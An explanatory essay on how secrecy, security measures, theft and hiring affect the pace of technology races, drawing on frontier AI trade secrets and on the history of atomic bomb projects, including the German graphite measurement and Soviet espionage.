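# How much security and secrecy change the pace of AI development

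## What the pace of development means and how secrecy, theft and hiring can change it

In a technology race, several organisations or states try to reach the same technical capability, each hoping to get there first or at least not to fall far behind. Competitors gain knowledge from each other by reading published work, hiring each other's engineers and studying each other's products, and some of them steal it. Governments and companies try to control this flow by keeping methods secret, vetting staff and guarding buildings and computers. In artificial intelligence (AI), a few American companies build the most capable systems and Chinese developers follow close behind, so many arguments about AI policy depend on how leaks and security affect the pace of development.

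The pace of AI development can mean three things. The leader's pace is how fast the most advanced developer improves its own systems. The follower's lag is the number of months between the leader reaching a capability and a rival matching it. The field's pace is how fast capability improves across all developers. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom treated faster development and a closer race as separate consequences of openness. He expected a little more openness to speed up development only modestly, and gave more weight to the closer race.

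Tighter security can slow a lab down and still widen its lead, as an invented example shows. Labs A and B score their systems in points on a common scale. A has 24 points and B has 12, and each gains 12 a year, so B is 12 months behind. Half of B's yearly gain comes from work that leaks out of A. A then tightens security, which stops the leaks but slows its own research by a quarter. A year later, A has 33 points instead of 36, and B has 18 instead of 24. A passed 18 points a year and a half earlier, so B's lag has grown from 12 months to 18. Together, the two labs have gained 15 points over the year instead of 24.

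The result reverses if none of B's progress comes from leaks. The same rules then slow A but not B, and B catches up after four years. Whether security preserves a lead therefore depends heavily on how much of the follower's progress came from the leader, which almost nobody knows.

### The channels

Theft can shorten B's lag behind A in two ways. If B steals A's finished system, the lag immediately drops to zero, but B's researchers work no faster than before. If B steals a better research method, the lag may barely change at first and then shrink for years.

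Secrecy lengthens the lag, because rivals have to find things out for themselves. It can also slow the lab that keeps the secret, because outsiders who cannot see a method cannot improve it and share the improvement. Labs that don't know about one another's work duplicate effort, as Bostrom pointed out, and able young researchers prefer employers who let them publish, since publications build their reputations. The main way secrecy could speed progress is by encouraging investment. A firm that cannot profit from its own ideas has less reason to pay for research, so a rule that forced every developer to be open might slow the whole field. Bostrom reached no general conclusion about the effect of such a rule, but he thought a single lab that chose to be more open could plausibly speed progress, at least in theoretical work. He was writing when Google, Facebook and Baidu regularly presented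 their latest research at conferences, and his conclusion concerns small changes from that fairly open starting point.

Security measures directly slow whoever adopts them. The usual ones are vetting, restrictions on travel and communication, and compartmentalisation, which means giving people only the information their task requires. The historian of science Steven Shapin gives an example in *Loose Talk* (2021), a review of Alex Wellerstein's history of American nuclear secrecy. After Soviet spies were exposed around 1950, he writes, political vetting and compartmentalisation put the build-up of the American arsenal at risk just when the weapons laboratories needed as many good scientists as they could get.

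Hiring spreads knowledge because people take what they know to their new employer. Bostrom counted the movement of staff and interns among the important ways AI ideas spread. When a rival hires an engineer from the leader, the leader loses that engineer, whereas it keeps the original when a rival steals a copy of a file.

The last channel is the existence proof, the knowledge that something can be done, which helps rivals even if they have no contact with the developer and the method stays secret. Before August 1945, many Allied and German scientists thought that an atomic weapon was impossible or would take too many resources in wartime. Once the United States had destroyed Hiroshima, as Shapin puts it, "the biggest secret was out". A government that knows a goal is reachable can stop debating whether to try and move its people and money to the attempt. Companies that sell their technology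 show what is possible with every product, and internal security cannot prevent this.

### What a stolen document is worth

A rival that obtains the complete written instructions for a new device may still save little time. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins followed physicists who were trying to copy a new type of carbon dioxide laser, and he published the work in *The TEA Set* (1974). The journals contained very good information on how to build one. But Collins recalled in Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge* (2021) that nobody got the laser to work without having spent time in a laboratory that already had a working one.

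People who built the laser from its circuit diagram could not get it to fire because one wire was too long. The diagram showed a capacitor connected to the top electrode. The capacitor was big and heavy, so they naturally stood it on the bench, which required a long wire up to the electrode. A long wire has high inductance, meaning that it opposes rapid changes in current. Visitors to a working laboratory had seen the awkward metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode, and they built one too. They had picked up tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people gain by practice and cannot fully write down.

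The recipient's own preparation matters as much. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, used that term for a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside information, assimilate it and apply it commercially. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows about related subjects. For example, students who had already learned the programming language Pascal learned a second language, LISP, much more effectively than students who started with LISP, in part because they better understood the concepts involved. Firms that do their own research are likewise better at using other people's, and a firm that neglects a field early may be unable to enter it later. If only one expert understands the incoming material and colleagues lack the background to follow the explanation, the organisation absorbs very little.

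In a technology race, the term needs a slightly broader meaning that includes equipment and money as well as skill, because a laboratory that knows where to put capacitors can't use that knowledge without the capacitors.

This makes it hard to value a theft. The rival best prepared to use a stolen document is often the one that was closest to working out the contents unaided, so it learns the most from the document but may save the least time. A rival that is far behind could save years, but may be unable to use the document well enough to do so.

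### What an AI company has to protect

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusts over months of training until the model performs well. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Helen Toner (2026) divided the trade secrets of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) into models and the three inputs that produce them. Toner runs a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board.

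The weights are the most valuable asset by her account. For a leading model they probably fill a file of several terabytes, which makes theft difficult but possible, and a thief would need little else to use them. Algorithmic secrets, the privately held techniques for designing and training models, can often be stated in a few sentences, and researchers who change jobs frequently carry them to other companies and countries. Training datasets include trillions of words of scraped text, but also carefully written examples and rankings of answers, which take far more effort per word. The designs of the specialised chips that supply the computing power, or compute, are of limited use to a thief without access to leading-edge chip factories, nearly all of which belong to the Taiwanese company TSMC.

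Algorithmic secrets are the hardest of these to define. The fullest attempt is in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the American research organisation RAND. It defines "algorithmic insights" as new techniques, methods and design knowledge that "materially improve" an AI system by making it more efficient, more capable, easier to deploy or better in some comparable way. The definition covers both the idea and its implementation, at any stage from designing a model to making a finished one cheaper to run. It excludes weights, raw datasets and compute, as well as general knowledge that is already public, unless a company has packaged that knowledge into its own implementation.

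Four properties bear on how well a company can protect an insight:

- Size. One person can memorise a tuning trick of two sentences. A training pipeline of tens of thousands of lines of code is much harder to carry out of the building.
- Access. The more engineers and contractors who need the insight for their daily work, the more people a spy can approach.
- Medium. An insight may sit in source code, in slides for the management or only in somebody's head, and each place calls for a different kind of spying. Many insights sit in several places at once.
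- Observability. Some training tricks leave no visible trace in the product. Others are plain to any customer, such as the idea of a reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before it answers.

Two more bear on what the insight is worth to whoever takes it:

- Transferability. A technique that works across many models, tasks and types of chip is a better prize than one that suits a single system.
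- Shelf life. An insight loses its value when something better replaces it or when a rival discovers it independently, which may take weeks or years.

Shelf life is the property closest to the follower's lag, since a secret can hold a rival back only until the rival finds it, or something better, independently. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues saw no strong link between how much an insight matters and how easy it is to defend. Their example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The mechanism is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. This judgement rests on a workshop and interviews with 20 specialists, and on reading, so it is informed opinion about where leaks could happen rather than a count of actual leaks. The researchers grade defences into five security levels and expect the higher levels to disrupt daily work more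 when protecting insights than when protecting weights, because a company can keep weights on a guarded server but cannot do the same with its staff's conversations.

### A stolen model and a stolen method

A thief who steals a model's weights and has enough chips can run the model immediately and adapt it to new uses, without doing any of the research that produced it. But the stolen model becomes outdated as the leader develops better ones. A stolen research insight improves the models the thief trains afterwards, though it doesn't provide a model to run right away. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who had stolen the core techniques before they were published would not have had a usable system immediately, but would have had an advantage in every later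 generation of language models they could train.

A training recipe is useful only to an organisation with the compute, data and engineers to carry it out, although a thief without them can still sell it to someone better equipped. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) estimates how much compute matters relative to technique by comparing 809 language models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on a broad test called MMLU-Pro. Among the best-performing models, the paper attributes 80 to 90% of the differences in performance to training compute. Over the period, techniques shared across the field multiplied effective compute (computing power times the efficiency of the algorithms that use it) by 7.5, while the compute behind the top model grew roughly 5,000-fold.

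The results are different for smaller models. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a fixed, modest score fell by a factor of 50, and private and shared techniques contributed about equally to the gains in efficiency. Based on these figures, a stolen insight would help a rival a lot if it wants a good, cheap model, but much less if it wants to overtake the leader without the leader's chips.

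Mertens and colleagues, however, model each company's private advantage as constant over the whole period. A trick that only one company had for six months would therefore fall mostly into the variation their model leaves unexplained, which is between 32 and 47% across their samples. The secrets that matter most in a race may well be short-lived ones like this.

### The missing counterfactual

The claim that a theft saved a rival two years compares the rival's actual progress with the progress it would have made without the stolen material, which nobody observes. In the invented example above, an outsider looking at lab B after the lockdown would see the 18 points but could not see the 24. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues decline to quantify the impact of any particular theft. Toner similarly says that public information does not show how much distillation, the training of one model on the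 outputs of another, has contributed to Chinese progress.

Historians and economists have to estimate the effects of leaks and secrecy indirectly. They can establish what the recipient already knew when the documents arrived, or compare what happened with forecasts that informed people made beforehand. Where a law changed in one place but not in another, they can compare the two places. All these methods are unreliable to some degree because leaks and secrecy are not random. Spies target the most important technologies, on which their own governments are already spending heavily. Companies tighten security when they are ahead, so long leads and strict secrecy tend to appear together whether or not one causes the other. A stolen blueprint may also arrive at about the same time as public news that the technology works, so the historian has to judge how much of the later progress came from each.

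## Secrecy in the atomic bomb project, 1939 to 1945

The best-known claim that secrecy decided a technology race is about a measurement of graphite, and recent work on the German records gives good reasons to doubt it. In the spring of 1940, physicists in New York found that graphite looked suitable for a nuclear reactor, and they kept the result secret. Nine months later a German laboratory reached the opposite conclusion, and Germany never got a reactor to work. Some historians have connected Germany's failure to the secrecy in New York.

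### How physicists stopped publishing

In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Germany discovered that a neutron can split the nucleus of a uranium atom. If each split, or fission, releases new neutrons, these can split more nuclei in a chain reaction, which could power a reactor or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had worried about such a reaction for years. In January 1939 he asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on fission secret. Fermi thought a chain reaction unlikely and answered "Nuts!", as Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976).

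Szilard also wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, whose team was running a similar experiment, and promised to cable if the Americans agreed on any restriction. After weeks without a cable, the French team reported in March that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing but were holding back their papers. Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard objected that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, on which a chain reaction depends.

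At the end of March, Szilard's circle proposed a system that would have kept most of the benefits of publication. Physicists would send papers to journals to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime. Leading British physicists agreed, and so did Niels Bohr, although he doubted that anyone could keep such results from military experts. Joliot refused because he believed in open science, and his team feared that rivals would publish first and make it harder for the French to raise money for nuclear power. A mistaken American news release had also led the team to think that the main result was already public.

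In April, Joliot's team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Weart credits this note with setting off officially supported research in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union. In Germany alone, physicists sent two letters to government offices. Scientists in all these countries were already interested in fission, so the programmes would probably have started without the note, but later. This is still a fairly clear case of one open publication speeding up the whole field.

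After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but scientists in the neutral United States kept publishing. Szilard asked the American government's uranium committee to act, and in April 1940 an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves. By then Szilard was already withholding his own paper on how to build a reactor. In May he persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to withhold a paper in which Turner predicted that a reactor would produce a new element capable of fission. That element, later named plutonium, offered the easiest route to a bomb.

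Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, set up the system that finally worked. In June 1940 he began asking journal editors to send papers on fission to his committee at the National Research Council before printing them. The committee members commented by mail, cleared harmless papers for publication and sent sensitive ones only to a limited number of researchers. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates, so that nobody would lose credit. The *Physical Review* unintentionally helped his cause by printing a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson in Berkeley, who had observed the first step towards plutonium without seeing what it meant for fission. Physicists as far away as Britain protested its publication. Within weeks, Breit's committee controlled American publication on fission, with no government participation.

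This was almost a year and a half after Szilard's first request. By then, anyone could read that fission releases two or three neutrons and that uranium-235, a rare and slightly lighter form of the metal, is the form that matters for a bomb. The physicists were still in time to withhold the details of how to build a reactor and how little uranium-235 a bomb would need.

### The graphite result

A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they cause more fissions. The moderator must absorb very few neutrons. The main candidates were carbon, in the form of graphite, and heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen and came almost entirely from one plant in Norway. Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson measured carbon's absorption in April 1940 and found it very low. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the value. Fermi lost his temper,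 but George Pegram, who headed the physics department, took Szilard's side.

Weart thought that publishing the figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. German scientists later measured a much higher absorption, gave up on graphite and relied on heavy water, of which they never had enough. He argued that the American figure could have led them to a different approach.

Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen made the German measurement in Heidelberg in January 1941. They packed graphite bricks into a sphere, let neutrons diffuse through it and recorded how the number of neutrons changed with depth. This gave them the diffusion length L, a measure of how far neutrons get before the graphite absorbs them. Physicists express absorption as a cross-section, the target area that each atom effectively presents to a neutron, and Bothe calculated it as

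σₐ = 1 / (3N²σₛL²)

where N is the number of atoms per unit of volume and σₛ is the cross-section for scattering, in which the neutron merely bounces off. With a diffusion length of 36 cm, he arrived at 9.2 millibarns (a millibarn is 10⁻²⁷ cm²). A colleague had calculated that a reactor could not work if the figure was above 7.8.

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, used the wartime reports and modern data to redo Bothe's calculation. Bothe, like Fermi, had used too low a value for σₛ, and the correct one brings Bothe's result down to 7.7. Pure carbon would give 3.2. Most of the difference came from boron, an impurity that absorbs neutrons extremely well, so Bothe was right about the graphite he could get, although he was wrong about carbon itself. His graphite came from Siemens and was the purest that Germany made in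 large quantities, yet it contained more boron than any that Fermi's team considered. The graphite made for Fermi's first working reactor had an absorption of 4.1.

The Germans would have learned little new from Fermi's figure. He had measured 3.0 millibarns for pure carbon, exactly the value that Werner Heisenberg, the leading theorist of the German project, had predicted in 1939. Park and colleagues think errors in Fermi's experiment brought his result so close to the true value. When the Americans repeated the measurement in 1942, they found 4.9 millibarns. By April 1941 Wilhelm Hanle in Göttingen suspected, from his own tests, that boron had spoiled Bothe's result. An American paper would have strengthened his case. But when the German army reviewed the project in February 1942, the reviewers already knew about the boron and rejected graphite anyway, because they thought making it purer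 was practically impossible.

The Americans nearly came to the same view. Their suppliers insisted that they could not control the boron in their graphite, and in early 1941 Szilard thought that other moderators looked more promising. In the winter of 1941–42, two physicists visited a small firm in Pennsylvania that made graphite from unusually pure petroleum coke from a nearby oil company. A much larger producer made hundreds of tonnes of graphite from the same coke, with the highest priority rating in the war economy. Germany's imports of American petroleum coke had ended in January 1940, and its steel industry was short of every kind of coke.

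One piece of evidence against this is a 1947 letter to Heisenberg, in which a former Siemens factory director wrote that the firm could have supplied purer graphite for scientific purposes at any time, but nobody had asked. Heisenberg replied that the director was probably right. Park and colleagues suspect that the director was thinking of a hotter furnace, which drives off many impurities but leaves the boron. He was also writing about graphite for experiments, whereas Fermi's first reactor used about 350 tonnes.

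Heavy water may in any case have been the better choice for a country that had occupied Norway. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026) take this view in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* They date the army's decision to use heavy water to May 1940, but also say it was based on Bothe's measurement, which came eight months later. Park and colleagues date the decision to the February 1942 review. If May 1940 is right, an American paper on a measurement made that April would almost certainly have appeared too late to affect the decision.

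Using heavy water had not put Germany behind by the middle of 1942 either. Experimental reactors in Leipzig and Chicago first produced more neutrons than they absorbed within a month or two of each other, though neither could yet sustain a reaction unaided. The Leipzig reactor contained 140 kg of heavy water. Fermi's reactor in Chicago contained about 32 tonnes of graphite, and by December he had ten times as much. The German project's budget for the whole war was about 10 million marks, while the V-2 rocket cost 2 billion. Popp and colleagues disagree with Mark Walker, the leading historian of the German project, about how hard its scientists tried, but they agree with him that the German state never started a large bomb programme. The best remaining argument that the graphite secret mattered is that an early working reactor might have persuaded the state to start one, but Germany would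 first have had to find several hundred tonnes of purer graphite.

According to Popp and colleagues, German scientists learned from McMillan and Abelson's letter that a reactor would produce a long-lived new element, and anyone who knew the published theory of fission could infer that it might suit a bomb. To make even a trace of the element for study, they needed a cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator. The United States had nine in 1939. Germany finished its first suitable one shortly before the end of the war, and Heisenberg blocked a plan to bring one from occupied Copenhagen. Germany had capable physicists, but it lacked the equipment and political support to make use of the American clue.

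Withholding the graphite result did the Americans very little harm and was a sensible precaution given what they knew in 1940. It probably added little to Germany's lag.

### Silence as a clue

Halting publication can itself reveal secret research. During the war, Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, noticed that papers on fission had disappeared from Western journals. He took this as evidence of a secret bomb programme and urged the Soviet leadership to start its own. His inference was good, because leading physicists in several countries were unlikely to have all lost interest in the most exciting subject in their field at the same time.

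It is unclear how much Flerov's warning sped up the Soviet project. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, traces the project's start to intelligence about foreign work, including some in Germany, and to the physicist Abram Ioffe, who drafted the order that Stalin signed on 28 September 1942. The project then grew slowly. Holloway estimates that it employed about 1,000 people or fewer in early 1945, and Stalin made it a crash programme only after Hiroshima. Even if Flerov brought the start forward by some months, the project was then still a small laboratory effort that had to compete with the war for staff.

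Soviet physicists had also learned a lot before the secrecy began. Rudolf Peierls, a German refugee in Birmingham, had wondered whether to publish his method for calculating how much material an explosive chain reaction requires, but he did publish it. In 1941, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton used the method to calculate that a bomb would need about 10 kg of uranium-235. The German invasion that June stopped their work before they could publish it.

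### Compartments inside the American project

Breit's committee kept results from outsiders. General Leslie Groves, who took charge of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, in 1942, also kept the project's own members from learning about each other's work. He said this compartmentalisation protected secrets and kept scientists working on their own jobs. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory that designed the bomb, insisted that his scientists had to discuss problems freely with one another, and Groves let them do so inside the laboratory. After the war, Szilard claimed that compartmentalisation had delayed the bomb.

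All three men had a personal stake in the system they were judging, and none of them could see how the same project would have gone under different rules. But the project's known size and timetable give some indication of who was right.

German intelligence services apparently had no idea of the size of the American effort, which Groves could cite as a success for secrecy. Popp and colleagues add that the services may have had no desire to find out, so their ignorance is weak evidence of how good the protection was. Compartmentalization did not keep out Soviet spies such as Klaus Fuchs, who worked at Los Alamos.

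Oppenheimer's exception was easier to grant because it covered only a small part of the project. The project's workforce peaked at about 125,000 in mid-1944, many of them in construction, while Los Alamos never had more than about 2,500 scientists, engineers and technicians. Groves could therefore allow open discussion there and keep the compartments almost everywhere else. The argument for discussion was also strongest at Los Alamos, where physicists, chemists and explosives experts had to work together on the laboratory's hardest problem. They had to squeeze a piece of plutonium with explosives that all fired within about a millionth of a second of each other. This makes Oppenheimer's case plausible but doesn't show how much time he saved.

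Szilard's claim is hard to assess because the bomb's timing also depended on how quickly factories could produce enriched uranium and plutonium. The reactors at Hanford, in Washington state, did not send their first plutonium to Los Alamos until February 1945. By mid-August, the plants at Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, had produced enough enriched uranium for only one bomb. Better communication between the scientists could have brought the bomb forward substantially only if it had led to earlier or faster factories. Compartments may have slowed the factories too, but showing that would require evidence from the plants themselves, and Szilard, a physicist in Chicago, made only a general complaint.

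Deciding sooner to build the plants could have saved more time. Szilard's recollections of the early years describe long delays, most of which had little to do with secrecy. He wrote that nobody in the United States ran an experiment aimed at a chain reaction in natural uranium between the end of June 1939 and the spring of 1940, because funding had not arrived and few people felt any urgency. In June 1940 the government dissolved a new advisory group as soon as it met. Officials feared a congressional investigation if the money was wasted and the advisers were recent immigrants, like Szilard and Fermi. Szilard thought this stopped American work on uranium for six months.

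This delay at least has a stated length, and it came from distrust of foreign-born staff, which is a kind of vetting. But the actual delay was probably shorter than five months, and it affected the reactor work rather than the whole field. Glenn Seaborg's group in Berkeley began looking for plutonium that same summer and had a first sample by the end of the year. Columbia put Szilard on its payroll on 1 November, under a government contract worth $40,000.

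Some delays occurred even where information was shared. Peierls and Otto Frisch worked out in March 1940 that a bomb would have to use fast neutrons and nearly pure uranium-235. American scientists had access to the meetings of the British committee that followed this up. But an American review in May 1941 still described a bomb that used slow neutrons. The idea of a fast-neutron bomb appeared only in the next review, in July, 16 months after Peierls and Frisch's work.

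The German project is a rough comparison, since it also restricted access to research. The army's weapons office distributed reports on a "need-to-know" basis, and Bothe apparently never learned directly that Hanle had found boron in his graphite. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project* (2013), counts the lack of shared knowledge among the German programme's many problems. In the same month as Bothe's experiment, Fermi's team met the same puzzle when the ash of their graphite absorbed far fewer neutrons than the graphite's boron content implied. Szilard could write about it to Herbert MacPherson, a physicist at another graphite company who had measured the boron for him. Szilard suggested, correctly, that much of the boron had escaped as the graphite burned. MacPherson replied that such a loss would be small and that further work was not worthwhile.

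## Soviet espionage and the date of the Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. The bomb was largely a copy of the American plutonium bomb, which spies at Los Alamos had described to Moscow in 1945. Estimates of the time the spies saved range from some months to about three years. The true figure is probably between a few months and two years, because the Soviet Union did not have enough plutonium for a bomb until mid-1949, however much its scientists knew about the design.

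Spies can help a rival catch up sooner by persuading its leaders to start earlier, or by saving its scientists work once they have started. Soviet spies warned their leaders very early, but the leaders made little use of the warning.

### The warning

The historian John Earl Haynes told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that for a couple of years most of the useful intelligence came from Britain. In the autumn of 1941 John Cairncross, secretary to the chairman of a British scientific advisory committee, passed on the report of the MAUD committee, which had followed up the work of Peierls and Frisch. The MAUD committee thought that 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium would make a bomb and that Britain could have one within a few years. The report reached Moscow in October, as the German army advanced on the city, and nobody acted on it for about a year. According to a Soviet intelligence officer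 quoted in Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, thought the enemy was trying to lure the Soviet Union into spending huge sums on work that had no future.

Igor Kurchatov, the physicist in charge of the small project that Stalin approved in September 1942, first saw the report that autumn and concluded that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet physicists had thought. In March 1943 he wrote two long letters to Mikhail Pervukhin, a deputy premier, comparing the intelligence with Soviet results and setting priorities for the project. Some of the intelligence only confirmed what his colleagues had found. In 1940 Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered spontaneous fission, in which uranium atoms split without being hit by a neutron. In reminiscences reposted by Libmonster, the bomb designer Yulii Khariton and his co-author Yuri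 Smirnov quote Kurchatov's remark that it was very important to learn that Frisch had confirmed the discovery. But Kurchatov also told Pervukhin that espionage had allowed the project "to bypass many very labor-intensive phases of working out the problem". By the middle of 1943 he had received 237 documents on plutonium and enriched uranium, according to *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*.

The warning got Kurchatov a laboratory but very little uranium. At the start he had 20 kg of it and two lathes, among other things, according to Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina (2025) in *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory*. Stalin's order had set a deadline of 1 January 1943 for an apparatus to separate uranium-235. In February the builders had only a draft, according to *About Implementation of the Decree No. 2352 cc* (Wilson Center, 1943), a progress report to the foreign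 minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. That July, Kurchatov asked for 100 tonnes of uranium over the next two years. In April 1944 the government ordered 500 kg of uranium metal for the year, about 1% of what his first reactor eventually needed.

In September 1944, after a month studying 3,000 pages of new intelligence, Kurchatov wrote to Beria that foreign work on uranium had reached a colossal scale, while the Soviet project remained completely unsatisfactory, especially in its supply of raw materials. His laboratory had about 100 people that year, including support staff.

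By the summer of 1945, Soviet intelligence had reported that the Americans would test a plutonium bomb in July. But Stalin did not make the Soviet project his highest priority until 20 August, two weeks after Hiroshima. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that the Soviet Union did not know at that point where it would get its uranium, because it had not prospected for any. The lack of prospecting was probably the most serious consequence of ignoring the spies. If Stalin had ordered a serious search for ore in 1942, the bomb might have come a good deal earlier, though a country fighting for survival had few geologists and miners to spare.

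The Soviet project's work in the three years before Hiroshima was still useful. By early 1944 Kurchatov's laboratory had finished its theoretical work and was waiting for uranium. When funding came after Hiroshima, he had a trained team and a plan, and his first reactor was running within 16 months. Without the intelligence, the project might have started from almost nothing in August 1945. The usual estimates of how much time espionage saved don't separate this head start from the value of the stolen designs.

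### The design

The most important spy was Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who fled to Britain and later came to the United States with a British scientific mission. In New York he worked on gaseous diffusion, the method of enriching uranium that the Americans later adopted almost exclusively. He moved to Los Alamos in August 1944. In June 1945 he gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, including a sketch, the components and important dimensions.

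Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist, reported from Los Alamos before Fuchs did. He delivered an update on the plutonium bomb in December 1944, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets*. In August 1945 he handed over a sketch and documents, which his courier got past a police search in a box of tissues. David Greenglass, an army machinist, supplied drawings of the moulds for the explosive charges. Allan Nunn May, a British physicist in Canada, gave a Soviet officer uranium samples and a general report. Historians identified another spy, Oscar Seborer, only in 2019. One of his associates claimed that he had handed over the formula for the bomb, but the details of his work were still in classified files, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in US Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019).

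Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass spied on the Manhattan Project without knowing about one another, so Moscow could check their reports against each other. This mattered to Beria, the secret police chief, because he expected disinformation.

The most valuable information the spies passed on was that plutonium from a reactor undergoes a lot of spontaneous fission, which rules out the simplest bomb design. That design fires one piece of nuclear material into another, as in a gun, so that together they are large enough for an explosive chain reaction. With reactor plutonium, stray neutrons from spontaneous fission would start the reaction before the two pieces had fully met, and the bomb would blow itself apart with little effect. Plutonium must instead be squeezed with explosives, a method called implosion, which was the hardest problem at Los Alamos. Holloway says the information about spontaneous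 fission was totally new to the Soviets, who had no plutonium samples to measure.

Even with Fuchs's description, Khariton's team had to check everything themselves because they could not be sure it was reliable, according to a 1995 review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books. Soviet secrecy added to the work. Kurchatov could not say where his ideas came from, so he proposed promising lines of research at seminars, and his colleagues worked out the results independently. Many of them admired his intuition or assumed that another Soviet group was studying the same problem. *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry* describes looser restrictions, with Kurchatov permitted to show documents to the deputies who ran each part of the project. Either way, most of the scientists had to derive results that Kurchatov had already read.

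Checking a known answer is usually much faster than finding it, and the Soviet Union had physicists who could do the checking. Khariton and Zeldovich had calculated the amount of uranium-235 needed for a bomb before any of this intelligence arrived. Khariton told Holloway that he and Kurchatov copied the American design because they were under pressure to finish quickly and had the information they needed to copy it.

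### Estimates of the time saved

Writers often say that the spies saved the Soviet Union one to two years, but the range has no clear origin. The earliest reasoned figure appears to be in *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a study by the staff of the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. The staff concluded that Fuchs, May, Greenglass and the physicist Bruno Pontecorvo had advanced the Soviet programme by "18 months as a minimum". This figure is in the middle of the popular range and may have inspired it, but the later estimates described below do not refer to it.

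The committee's staff argued that the spies had let the Soviets avoid the Americans' mistakes. The United States had built three uranium enrichment plants, each using a different process, and one process, which Fuchs knew well, proved far better than the others. The staff also thought that if the United States had known early in the war what the Soviets had learned by the end of 1945, the American project would have been at least 18 months further ahead by 1951.

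This reasoning assumes that the same knowledge would save both countries the same amount of time, although the Americans had uranium from the Belgian Congo and the Soviets had to find theirs. The example of the three plants doesn't apply to the first Soviet bomb, which used plutonium. The Soviet Union had no highly enriched uranium until 1951, and according to Holloway it pursued every route at once, as the Americans had. The staff also included Pontecorvo, a reactor expert, in its reasoning without knowing whether he had passed on anything before he fled to the Soviet Union in September 1950, a year after the test.

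Most later estimates are less explicit. Jeremy Stone, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Conscience, Arrogation and the Atomic Scientists* (1994), wrote that the spies may have saved about two years "according to some estimates", without naming a source. In Carnegie Quarterly, Barry Rosenberg reported Holloway's view that stolen secrets had saved months or even years. Rosenberg added that by the "best estimates", also unnamed, the Soviet Union could have built a bomb without them by 1951 or 1952, which would mean they saved about one and a half to three years.

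Kovalchuk and colleagues estimate that intelligence saved the Soviet programme about a year. They work at the institute that grew out of Kurchatov's laboratory, so they have some reason to favour a low figure, and they do not show how they reached it. Khariton wrote only that intelligence saved time and helped prevent a failure at the first test.

Because these figures are not independent measurements, their rough agreement is weak evidence that they are right. American surprise at the 1949 test is also weak evidence, since Kurchatov had originally promised a bomb by 1947 and the test was about two years late by the Soviets' own schedule.

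### Waiting for plutonium

A plutonium bomb requires both a working design and enough plutonium, so the earliest possible date for a test is the later of two dates:

test date = max(design ready, plutonium ready)

The Soviet Union had its plutonium in the middle of 1949. Suppose that its scientists, working alone, would have finished the design at the start of 1949, and that spies brought this forward to the start of 1947. The theft would have saved two years of design work without making the test any earlier, because the test still had to wait for the plutonium. If the scientists would otherwise have finished in the middle of 1950, the same theft would have brought the test forward by one year.

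Getting the plutonium took a long series of steps, each dependent on the one before. Miners had to dig up uranium ore, and factories had to turn it into very pure metal. Kurchatov's experimental reactor, which used nearly 50 tonnes of uranium and 450 tonnes of graphite, started on 25 December 1946. A much larger reactor in the Urals reached full output in June 1948. A chemical plant to extract the plutonium opened that December, and a plant to turn it into metal followed in February 1949. Workers there made the plutonium parts in August, the month of the test. By then, the design was clearly not delaying the project.

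Holloway recalled in his interview that problems closed the first plutonium reactor for a year. The stoppage was probably shorter, since only about a year passed between the reactor reaching full output and the production of enough plutonium for a bomb. But any stoppage at that point would have delayed the test directly.

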